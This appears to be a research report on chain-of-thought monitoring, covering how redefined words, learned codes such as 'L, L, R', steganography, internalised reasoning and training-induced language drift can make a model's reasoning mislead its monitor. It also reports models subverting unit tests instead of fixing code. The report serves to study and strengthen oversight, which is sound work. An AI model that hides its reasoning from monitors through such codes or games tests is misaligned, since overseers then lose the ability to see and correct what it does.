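# Chain-of-thought monitors facing redefined or coded vocabulary

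## What a monitor reads, and how a word can mislead it

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes as it works on a task, before it answers or acts. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second program, the monitor, reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or pass the case to a person. The method depends on words meaning the same thing to the monitor as to the model, which they usually do. But an instruction earlier in the conversation can give a word a new meaning, and training can do the same more slowly. The monitor may then misjudge what the model is about to do, even when the text is fluent.

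### Why developers read the reasoning

Language models increasingly work as agents, running code and using tools over many steps with little supervision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well an overseer can tell what such a system is doing. According to its *Technical primer* (2026), the overseer can draw on the system's actions, its outputs and any other available evidence.

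A model's actions alone often give a monitor little evidence of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model in training that had to complete a partly written code repository so that all its unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) would pass. Sometimes the model subverted the tests instead of fixing the code, and it often wrote beforehand that it would, in phrases like "Let's hack". A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught far more of this than one that saw only the actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which covers a wider range of evaluations, also found that monitors did better with the reasoning than with actions alone, and that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

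A model may write down a plan its developer would object to. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from most of the large AI companies, attribute this to how developers train reasoning models. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards correct final results and leaves the reasoning text ungraded, so it puts little direct pressure on the model to make that text look acceptable, at least until a developer starts penalising what it contains.

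The same paper makes the main case for expecting the text to be informative, and part of that case concerns architecture. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes each token (a word or piece of a word) up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can travel from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, but it can return from a higher layer to a lower one only if the model writes a token and reads it back in at the bottom of the stack. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can hold therefore has to go through the written text, which acts as the model's working memory. This means the model needs to think out loud on hard enough tasks. It may also do so on easier tasks out of habit, which helps a monitor but isn't guaranteed.

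A model's working memory is useful to a monitor only if the monitor can read it. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle give its tokens completely different meanings from ours, but they think current models mostly don't, because pretraining on human text leaves a strong tendency to use words as people do. This is their basis for the second half of what they call the externalized reasoning property, "By default, humans can understand this chain of thought."

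Of these two parts of the case, the need for written steps is more secure than their readability. The need follows from the architecture and lasts as long as developers keep that architecture, although the set of tasks that require written steps can shrink. Readability depends on the model's habits, which further training or a line in the prompt might change. Redefined and coded words threaten readability.

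*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) sketches how a developer could argue from the absence of bad reasoning to safety. The developer would first show that the model cannot do some dangerous thing without written steps, and then that a monitor would catch those steps if the model wrote them. This argument requires the monitor to understand the dangerous part of the reasoning, even if the chain of thought is not a complete record of what happened inside the model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps that no text monitor can close. Some harmful acts may take very little reasoning, and a model may do the incriminating part of its reasoning internally while the text stays harmless.

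### Three kinds of monitor and one coin

Suppose a model has to keep track of a coin that starts heads up. The first flip changes the side showing, the second leaves it the same, and the third changes it again. In plain words, the reasoning is "tails, tails, heads". If the model uses L for tails and R for heads, it can write "L, L, R" instead and still answer, correctly, that the coin shows heads. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalised a small model for using the ordinary words, and it came to write in this way. The coin example is harmless, but the same kind of code could hide any plan that a developer would want to know about.

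The simplest monitor searches the text for a list of forbidden strings. If the list contains "heads" and "tails", the monitor won't flag "L, L, R". The developer can add "L" and "R" to the list, but only after somebody notices the substitution. The monitor would then also flag a lot of harmless text that contains single capital letters.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to separate troubling cases from harmless ones, so how it classifies the coin case depends on those examples. If they all contained the plain words, the classifier may have learned little more than a longer word list. If they were more varied, it may have learned the pattern of a state that changes from flip to flip. Some classifiers, called probes, ignore the text and instead take the model's activations as input, which are the internal numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. OpenAI's *How we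 detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring. A probe for "heads" might still respond when the model writes R, provided the model represents the coin internally much as it did before, but this would have to be tested by experiment.

Another kind of monitor is a prompted language model, a general-purpose model instructed to look for misbehaviour. In the OpenAI experiment, the monitor was GPT-4o with a simple prompt. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that such monitors are now common and may review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both.

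A competent language model that can see the coin problem should find "L, L, R" easy to decode. The letter changes exactly when the side facing up changes, and the coin began heads up, so the L after the first change must mean tails. A monitor that can't see the problem can tell that something has two states, but not that it is a coin or which letter means which side. How much context a monitor sees may matter as much as how capable it is.

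### Six cases that are easy to confuse

Writers often group the coin letters with other kinds of hidden or coded text. It helps to ask whether the text looks innocent and whether it is load-bearing. Reasoning text is load-bearing when the model uses its particular words to reach the answer, so changing them changes the answer.

| Case | The coin, written this way | Does it look innocent? | Does the model compute with it? |
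|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined word | The prompt defines "left" as tails and "right" as heads; the model writes "left, left, right" | Yes, to a monitor that has not seen the definition | It can |
| Learned codebook | "L, L, R", with no definition anywhere in the context | To a word list, yes; a careful reader notices odd letters | Yes, in the coin experiment |
| Euphemism | "reverse, reverse, obverse" | Only to a word list that lacks these terms | Usually, since the words still carry the meaning |
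| Illegible text | A run of fragments that readers cannot follow | No | Sometimes; the fragments may also be noise |
| Steganographic messaging | The model already has the answer and hides "heads" in a paragraph about gardening | Yes | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | The model works out each flip inside the paragraph about gardening | Yes | Yes |

A codebook maps words as written to what the model uses them to mean. When a word is redefined, the codebook is in the context, and a monitor could read it if the developer passes the context along. A learned codebook exists only in the model's weights, so the monitor has to infer it. There is no sharp boundary between euphemisms and learned codebooks. Anyone can look up "obverse" and find that it means heads, but no dictionary connects R with heads, and many possible substitutes fall between those two.

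The distinction between steganographic messaging and steganographic reasoning is firmer. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) tests messaging by giving the model the values in the prompt, so that it only has to hide them. For steganographic reasoning, the model must work out each value, hide it, and read it back to work out the next, while producing a sensible answer about something else. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) describes this as combining two skills, computing an intermediate result and embedding it in a coherent cover text, in a single forward pass (one run through the model's layers).

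Messaging alone doesn't undermine the argument from working memory. If the model needed a long calculation to arrive at its secret, the calculation still had to pass through the text, where a monitor could have read it. (Messaging is a worry for other reasons, such as collusion between agents.) Steganographic reasoning would defeat the argument, because the text would contain the necessary steps but appear to be about an unrelated subject, such as gardening. Redefined words and learned codebooks also put the necessary steps in the text under the wrong names, but they disguise them less.

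A correct answer isn't enough to show that a model computes with its text. Tracking a coin amounts to checking whether the number of changes is odd or even, and Schulz and colleagues point out that a transformer can do this kind of calculation in parallel, without writing intermediate steps. They therefore compare a model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought. They also corrupt one value in the written trace and check whether the error carries through to the answer, which would show that the model was using the trace.

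### The words "steganographic" and "encoded"

Researchers use these terms in conflicting ways. Skaf and colleagues call the R and L in their coin experiment steganographic because the monitor cannot detect the reasoning and the model's answer depends on the letters. Schulz and colleagues class the same work as encoded reasoning because the model does not try to disguise the text as something else. Karpov counts both covert encodings and open ciphers as encoded reasoning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) treats "steganographic reasoning" and "encoded reasoning" as synonyms. Schulz's earlier paper lists three forms of encoded reasoning: steganography, linguistic drift and "alien reasoning". A reader who learns that models "can do steganography" therefore has to check whether the experiment involved two unusual letters or a whole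 hidden calculation.

In the rest of this report, "encoded reasoning" means any reasoning whose written form does not carry its ordinary meaning, whether or not it looks innocent. "Steganographic" describes only text that appears to be about something else, so the coin letters are encoded but not steganographic, regardless of how the title of their source paper describes them.

### Hidden from whom?

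Whether a code hides anything depends on the monitor. Skaf and colleagues build this into their definition, and note that a more powerful monitor may detect reasoning that another misses. Their monitor was a word list, so in their experiments "hidden" means that certain strings are absent.

Other experiments used a stricter test for evasion. Karpov had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each response alongside the question it was supposed to answer and judge whether anything was hidden in it. Schulz and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score each text for suspiciousness from 1 to 10 and counted a text as covert if it scored 3 or below. An evasion rate therefore means little unless one knows which monitor was used. The monitor's knowledge matters as well as its ability. Karpov also gave the responses to a "translator", a model that had the encoding instructions and tried to decode the message. The translator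 can understand a hidden message that the monitor misses.

A language model may easily spot a substitution that gets past a simpler first filter, which gives developers a reason to use both. But if even a strong monitor flags nothing, that is evidence only against codes it could have recognised with the context it had.

### Reasoning that leaves the text

A monitor can also find nothing because the reasoning was never in the text. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning internalised when the model uses the processing time that the chain of thought provides, but its choice of words carries no information. In the extreme case, the words are filler. Karpov includes a baseline in which the model writes 400 full stops before answering, to distinguish any benefit of a code from the effect of extra computation alone. Skaf and colleagues use a separate term, vacuous, for a chain of thought that contributes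 nothing to the behaviour.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility, or whether a reader can follow the text, from coverage, or whether the text contains the reasoning that the answer required. Internalised reasoning fails on coverage because it is missing from the text. A redefined word can mislead a reader without clearly failing either measure. "Left, left, right" is easy to follow and has a step for every flip, but a reader who takes it at face value will misunderstand what it describes.

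Models' internal reasoning is growing quickly. In September 2026, safety researchers were already saying that OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). UK AISI has since measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve with no written working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model reached about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of the time the models took.

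The causes seem to be ordinary improvements in models. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. This can happen without a codebook or a penalty on particular words. As this ability grows, fewer tasks force a model to write down its steps, and a better decoder can't recover steps that the model didn't write.

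## Words redefined earlier in the context

The simplest way to change what a word means to a model is to redefine it in the prompt. An experimenter can tell the model to read "letter" as "mouse", ask it to finish a sentence about a cat, and see which word it picks. Contracts, technical manuals and company glossaries also redefine ordinary words, so a monitor will encounter redefinitions even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

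### How a stated definition takes effect

Reading a definition changes a model's activations but not its weights, which still hold the word's ordinary meaning. Each time the word appears again, the attention mechanism (the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens) can retrieve the new meaning from the definition. The two meanings then compete to influence the next word.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured the competition between a word's old and new meanings. In one prompt, Wang defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor" under that definition. The correct answer was "forest", while "hospital" fit the old meaning. A control prompt gave the same definition to a word unrelated to hospitals, such as "class". The score was log P(forest) − log P(hospital), so a higher score means a stronger preference for the new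 meaning. In one small model, it was about 16.8 for "class" and 8.0 for "doctor". The model strongly preferred "forest" in both cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown no problem, but the old meaning roughly halved the margin.

All 11 open models in the study showed this interference. Their averages ranged from 1.3 to 2.7 on the natural-log scale, so the old association cut the odds of the new answer over the old one by a factor of roughly 4 to 15. Interference was strongest for arbitrary redefinitions such as "apple means river" and weakest for swaps of a word with its opposite. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions showed less interference.

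Wang also looked for the activations that carry a definition, using five very small models and definitions of the "small means big" type. Copying activations from the control prompt into the conflicting prompt restored nearly all of the lost margin, but only when Wang copied them at three places: the word being defined, its new meaning inside the definition, and the later use of the word. Copying at only the best two places restored between 59% and 89%. Recovery fell in all 142 cases when the activation at the new meaning came from a different item. In these models, at least, applying a definition seems to depend on a link between all three places, and later text might disturb that link.

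### One later sentence can undo a definition

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested how well a model keeps to a definition once other text follows it. They chose ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives and formed all 870 ordered pairs, since reading "letter" as "mouse" is different from reading "mouse" as "letter". For each pair, they told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, to interpret one word as if it were the other. They then gave it an unfinished sentence, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray", and recorded the probability that each of the two words would come next. The model wrote no reasoning before it answered.

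When the unfinished sentence came immediately after the definition, the average probability of the substituted word ("letter" in the cat sentence) rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the ordinary word fell from 18% to 2%. Defining "letter" as "mouse" produced this switch in sentences about mice but not in sentences about post.

The researchers then added another, unexplained sentence before the unfinished one. Some of these sentences used a word normally ("The mouse eats crumbs"), and others put it where its partner belonged ("The letter eats crumbs"). With no definition in the prompt, the swapped sentences had almost no effect. After "The letter eats crumbs", the model did not start calling the animal a letter, and "mouse" became about 5 points more likely.

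After a word was redefined, the same kinds of sentence mattered a lot. The table uses short illustrative sentences, with "letter" defined as "mouse".

| Relation to the definition | Inserted sentence | What the sentence implies | Effect on the cat sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | "The letter eats crumbs" | "Letter" names the animal | Preserved: almost no change |
| Contradicting | "She posted the mouse" | "Mouse" names the thing one posts | Reversed: "mouse" overtakes "letter" |
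| Competing | "The mouse eats crumbs" | The animal is still called a mouse | Reversed: "mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| Compatible | "She posted the letter" | "Letter" keeps its ordinary meaning too | Weakened: "letter" falls, but "mouse" does not rise to match |

Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model treats a definition as evidence that later usage can revise, rather than as a fixed rule. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that models may favour words they have just seen. This would explain both reversals, since the inserted sentence contains "mouse" each time. But it doesn't fit the compatible case well, because the sentence there contains "letter" and "letter" becomes less likely. They cannot tell which explanation is right without examining the model's internals.

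It also measures which word the model produces, which may differ from how the model understands the word when reading. One of four alternative wordings, tried on 56 pairs, told the model to change only its interpretation and not its own word choice, and the same broad pattern appeared. Production is still worth measuring for monitoring, because a monitor reads what the model writes. The more serious limits are that it tested only one model, on short sentences and without any reasoning. A model that reasons before it answers might keep to the definition for longer.

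### Meanings a model has to infer from use

A model can learn new relations between familiar words from a long run of consistent usage, although Qwen learned nothing from one odd sentence. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) arranged unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid and fed the open model Llama-3.1-8B a long list made by stepping at random from each word to one of its neighbours. The prompt didn't describe the grid, and the model had to continue the list with a valid neighbour of the last word.

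To see whether the grid had formed inside the model, the researchers computed a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the model's average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. The energy fell as the list grew longer, reaching its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. The model's activations therefore reorganised slightly before its behaviour changed.

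When Park and colleagues rearranged the days of the week into a new circle, the calendar order still dominated the model's activations, and the new order appeared only in weaker directions. But the model learned to follow the new order once it had enough context.

A model can also encode a new relation without being able to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, ran the grid task on four open models. The models did well when they could continue the list directly, but struggled when the list was in the user's message and their reply began a few formatting tokens later. Their activations encoded the grid equally well in both set-ups. Li and Campbell (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, similarly report that the usable form of a newly learned task appears only at certain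 tokens, while a passive trace of it persists throughout the context.

A harder version asked the models to apply a rule such as "move two steps down the grid". The best accuracy on the smaller grid was about 40%, but some models scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason at length before answering, did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but failed on grids they had to infer. The two Gemini models scored at or near the maximum once the prompt described the grid. Models of that generation could use a stated codebook far more easily than one they had to work out from examples.

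### Earlier tests and newer models

Researchers first studied redefinition because larger models seemed to be worse at it. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks where performance falls as models grow. One winning entry, Redefine, contained items like "Redefine π as 462", followed by a question about the first digit of π. In a sample, people agreed with the intended answers every time. In every model family, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the families the largest did no better than guessing. *Inverse Scaling* attributes this to larger models relying more on what they learned in pretraining.

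*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes the same failure on Python code that swaps the names of two built-in functions, and *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) reports it with altered physical constants and units. Early remedies did not help much. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the contest's tasks to Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. Most of the downward trends reversed at that size, but Redefine's did not. A worked example in the prompt flattened Redefine's trend, and written reasoning raised the largest model's score by only about 6 percentage points.

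Models trained to reason have since done better on some tests of redefinition but not others. On Redefine, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini performed about as well when they reasoned for longer, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved. But *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) reports that three frontier models kept reverting to the standard meanings on 30 logic and circuit problems with redefined operators. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the accuracy of a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when problems changed a familiar premise, such as the order of arithmetic operations.

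In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) provide the best recent evidence on whether a model keeps following an instruction when usage contradicts it. They told a model to answer every question with a fixed answer, such as "USA", then showed it up to 50 earlier replies in which it appeared to have answered "EU" instead. As with a redefined word, a stated rule conflicts with contrary usage, although this instruction does not redefine anything. Across 13 models, the average rate of following a fixed-answer instruction ranged from 1% to 99%, and general ability did not predict it. After three contrary replies, only six models still followed the instruction more than half the time.

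Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 17% to about 65% on fixed answers and from 57% to 92% on tasks that called for varied replies. It raised the open model Hermes-4's score from 2% to 68% on fixed answers, though Hermes-4 sometimes reached the right conclusion in its reasoning and then gave the wrong answer. A reasoning model would probably also retain a redefinition better than Qwen did. The newest systems in these studies are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and later ones may well do better.

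### What a monitor would need

None of these experiments includes a monitor, so applying their results to monitors is an inference. Suppose a company gives an agent a glossary that defines "archive" as "delete permanently", and the agent then writes that it will archive the customer records. To interpret this correctly, the monitor needs access to the glossary and has to connect "archive" to its definition there. It also has to determine whether the agent is still using that definition.

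If the monitor can't see the definition, greater ability may not help. Suppose half of a set of transcripts come from agents that use "archive" to mean "store" and half from agents that use it to mean "delete". The best possible accuracy in telling them apart is ½ + ½·TV, where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two groups of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the wording is the same in both groups, TV is 0 and the monitor can only guess. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested monitors in a similar case, though without redefined words, and their accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% whether a transcript had 2 turns or 64. Real transcripts usually contain more clues. If an agent "archives" files to free up disk space, a capable monitor might infer that it means "delete". Whatever the monitor can't recover adds to the information gap, which is the monitor's error in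 predicting what the model will do from what the model wrote.

A monitor that has the definition must still apply it many pages later. In another part of the same experiment, where monitors did have evidence to work with, two of the seven that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-session scores did not predict this drop. A monitor is also a language model with its own ordinary word associations, so the interference Wang measured should affect it too. It might still treat "archive" as less serious than "delete" after reading a glossary that gives them the same meaning.

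Conflicting usage is harder to handle because the correct reading depends on what the monitored model does. In the Qwen study, both reversals brought back the ordinary word. A monitor that applied the definition would then misread the text, while one that had never seen the definition would read it correctly. In a long chain of thought, the model's own earlier sentences could have the same effect as the inserted ones. If the model uses the word in its ordinary sense once, the redefinition may not last.

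Even if the monitor is a copy of the monitored model, the two may resolve conflicts differently, because the monitor sees the conflict laid out differently. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models pairs of conflicting instructions. The models followed the earlier instruction 72% to 95% of the time when both were in a single message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. An agent typically sees a definition and the contrary usage in separate messages, while its monitor may get the whole transcript in one. The effect may be weaker for a monitor, which is supposed to interpret the instructions rather than obey them, but it can't be assumed to disappear.

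At most about 3% of replies in that study mentioned the conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that most proprietary models detect conflicting instructions well when asked to look for them, but rarely mention them unprompted. A developer could therefore tell the monitor to list every redefined term and any later use that doesn't fit the new definition.

### Full context, reasoning alone or a summary

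A monitor with the full context is the only one of the three that is sure to receive both the definition and the usage that may have overturned it. However, the full context is longer and more expensive to process, and the extra text can make the monitor's judgment worse. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) counted cases in which a small monitor correctly flagged a rule violation from the final answer alone, but passed the same answer after also reading the model's self-justifying reasoning. These cases became more common as training went on. A glossary could mislead a monitor in a similar way if the monitor took the glossary's presence as a sign that the usage was harmless.

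A monitor given only the reasoning does well if the model restates the definition as it works. Otherwise the monitor has to infer the definition from how the word is used, which is the kind of task GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 failed at on grids.

If a monitor reads only a summary, whether it can detect the redefined meaning depends on the summariser. A summariser given the glossary might translate the coded terms and write "the agent plans to delete the records". It might also drop the glossary as boilerplate and report that the agent is tidying up, leaving no odd phrasing for the monitor to flag. Attaching the original definitions to the summary would be an easy safeguard, though it would not show whether later usage had overridden them.

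Existing evaluations usually show the monitor more than the reasoning but less than the full context. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), for example, gives the monitor the chain of thought and some task-specific context, but not the final answer. The formal framework in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) likewise allows a monitor to use the prompt. Whether the monitor sees a definition then depends on what the evaluator counts as relevant context.

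Some studies vary what a monitor sees, and the differences can be large. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) calculates that a monitor reading only the final answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which a model acknowledges in its reasoning that a misleading hint influenced it. None of these comparisons involves a redefined word, so no one has yet measured how much a missing definition reduces a monitor's accuracy. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) holds the reasoning fixed and varies only whether the monitor sees a reference answer. Replacing the reference answer with the definition would test this effect directly, and adding a sentence that uses the word contrary to its definition would show whether the monitor and the model change their reading together.

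## Word meanings that drift during training

Training can also change what a word means to a model without leaving a definition in the context for a monitor to look up. In language drift, a model's wording or word meanings move away from human usage during training. This can happen without any intent to hide something or any penalty on the reasoning text, because the training gives the model no reason to keep using words as people do.

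### Agents that share a language

Researchers saw meanings shift well before reasoning models existed, in pairs of agents that had to cooperate by sending messages. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a game simple enough to solve exactly. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. The pair scores if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, whatever the message was.

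Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor sends the message that fits the shape, and θ_E the probability that the executor pushes the button the message names. The pair wins when both follow English or both reverse it, so the expected reward is

θ_I·θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)

Training raises θ_I when θ_E is above ½ and lowers it when θ_E is below ½, and θ_I affects θ_E in the same way. If the two start with a sum below 1, both end at 0. Suppose the executor follows English 60% of the time (θ_E = 0.6) but the instructor sends the fitting message only 30% of the time (θ_I = 0.3). At first, θ_E falls twice as fast as θ_I rises. Eventually "push red" means "push blue". The pair then wins every round, but the messages still look like ordinary English to anyone reading them.

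Training on a second task can prevent this. Jacob and colleagues added another instructor that had the same starting habits but played a version of the game with the winning buttons swapped. The two instructors' early errors pull the shared executor in opposite directions and cancel out. If the executor starts above ½, it keeps the English meanings and the instructors adapt to it. Training on several variants also reduced drift in the strategy game MiniRTS. There the instructor could only choose among 500 common human-written commands, so the grammar was fixed and only the meanings could drift.

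A reasoning model plays both parts, because it writes a chain of thought and reads it to produce an answer. Unlike the agents in the game, it has learned from an enormous amount of human text. It also uses the same words across thousands of tasks, which may keep their meanings steady, much as the second instructor did.

### Why rewarding the answer leaves the wording free

Given a prompt x, a reasoning model π writes a chain of thought z and then an answer y. Its chance of giving a particular answer adds up all the ways of getting there:

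π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Outcome-based reinforcement learning raises this total for the correct answer. Suppose a model tracking a coin switches from "tails, tails, heads" to "L, L, R" and changes how it reads those letters to match. The total stays the same, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages the switch. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts, would discourage it immediately, because the examples contain the word "tails".

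One possible initial cause of drift is the crude way reinforcement learning assigns credit. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) compares this to an athlete's lucky socks. When an attempt succeeds, training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt a little more likely. If the model stumbled over a word on the way to a correct answer, it becomes more likely to stumble there again.

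### A definition and three theorems

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turn this informal argument into mathematics. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, is their term for outcome-based reinforcement learning.) They define a model's language drift as an expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

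LD(π) = E_x [ KL( P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here P_human(· | x) is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for prompt x. The KL divergence averages log(P_human / π) over those texts. It is zero when the model matches this distribution exactly, and large when the model gives very low probability to something people write. Nobody can compute P_human, so the theorems treat it as fixed but unknown.

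They prove three things:

- **Reinforcement learning sets no limit on drift.** From any starting model, a training run can end with arbitrarily large drift without ever losing reward.
- **Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit.** For any starting model and dataset, there is a finite amount of drift that no run can exceed while it keeps fitting the data at least as well as it did at the start.
- **Any cap on drift also caps reward.** Whatever the cap, a model that may drift somewhat further can earn a higher expected reward.

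Sullivan and Koller prove the result about reinforcement learning by imagining a model that always writes the chain of thought people would be least likely to write, then gives the best answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the starting model never reduces the reward, but the drift goes to infinity.

The drift becomes infinite because the probability of every text except that chain of thought shrinks towards zero, not because it is strange. The proof would work equally well if the model always wrote the same clear English solution, so by this definition drift can be unlimited even when the text is readable.

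The limit for supervised training is also looser than it sounds, because it depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability among people and its probability in the training data, and that ratio could be enormous over all possible texts. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run may drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task. They also say that reinforcement learning allows drift but does not itself cause it, and they cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

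### Does limiting drift have to cost reward?

The theorem about caps matters most to developers. Sullivan and Koller think it suggests that developers of the most advanced models can't make reasoning easier to monitor during this kind of training without harming performance.

The proof uses the fact that people sometimes give wrong answers. The model with the highest possible reward never gives wrong answers, so it assigns zero probability to something people write, which makes its drift infinite. Any model with finite drift therefore has less than the maximum reward, and moving it slightly towards the maximum-reward model raises both its reward and its drift.

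This argument doesn't require the reasoning to change. Suppose people solving a certain kind of problem make a slip in the final answer 10% of the time. A model writes exactly the same reasoning as they do, with the same frequencies, but slips less often. The definition then gives these values:

| Wrong final answers | Expected reward | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as among people | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.14 |
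| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 0.999999 | 1.06 |

Drift rises without limit even though the wording of the reasoning doesn't change. In this example, the model also gets almost all of the available reward with very little drift. Sullivan and Koller say they haven't established how steep the trade-off is on real tasks.

They anticipate the objection that the answers alone could account for the drift. They reply that if a model gives different answers after the same reasoning, its interpretation of that reasoning has changed, which is also language drift. For example, on a task so hard that people usually get it wrong, a model that writes the same mistaken reasoning and then answers correctly can't be using the words in their original sense.

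That is right about the case they describe, and such a model would mislead a monitor badly. But a model can also improve by writing good reasoning more often. Suppose one person in a thousand solves the hard problem with a clear argument, and the model learns to write that kind of argument 999 times in a thousand. Its drift is about 6.9, far more than anything in the table, yet a person could follow every line. The theorem shows that a model has to differ from people to outperform them, but not that its words have to change meaning.

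Sullivan and Koller haven't tested this theorem experimentally, though they plan to. They point instead to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that was trained on final results and mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. When DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, the reasoning became more readable but performance fell, though only slightly according to DeepSeek's report, which is quoted in the discussion under 1a3orn's essay. It is also unclear how much mixing languages has to do with drift, since bilingual people mix languages too.

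### An experiment on school arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller tested whether drift happens in practice by training three small open models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. They used versions that had only been pretrained. School arithmetic is hard for models this weak, so it could stand in for the much harder problems that leading developers train on. GSM8K also includes written solutions, which supervised fine-tuning needs. They trained each model both ways with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

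Since they couldn't measure drift directly, they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and asked three small chat models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

The legibility rows in the results table show the total, across the cut points, of how much better readers did on reasoning from reinforcement learning than on reasoning from supervised training. A negative number means the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow.

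| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, counting first and last answers | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to the chat models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, at matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs of the same model | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
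| The same, at matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow but barely affected Qwen's. The gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with similar accuracy. Matching accuracy matters because a model that reasons badly is hard to predict however clearly it writes.

They also tested whether the models used their written reasoning. Replacing a chain of thought with one of similar length from another question cut the probability of the original answer by about 0.6 to 0.7 in the Llama runs trained by reinforcement learning, and by about 0.3 to 0.5 in the Gemma ones. The answers therefore depended on the content of the reasoning. The test doesn't show that they depended on the unusual phrasing, because the replacement text also contained the wrong numbers.

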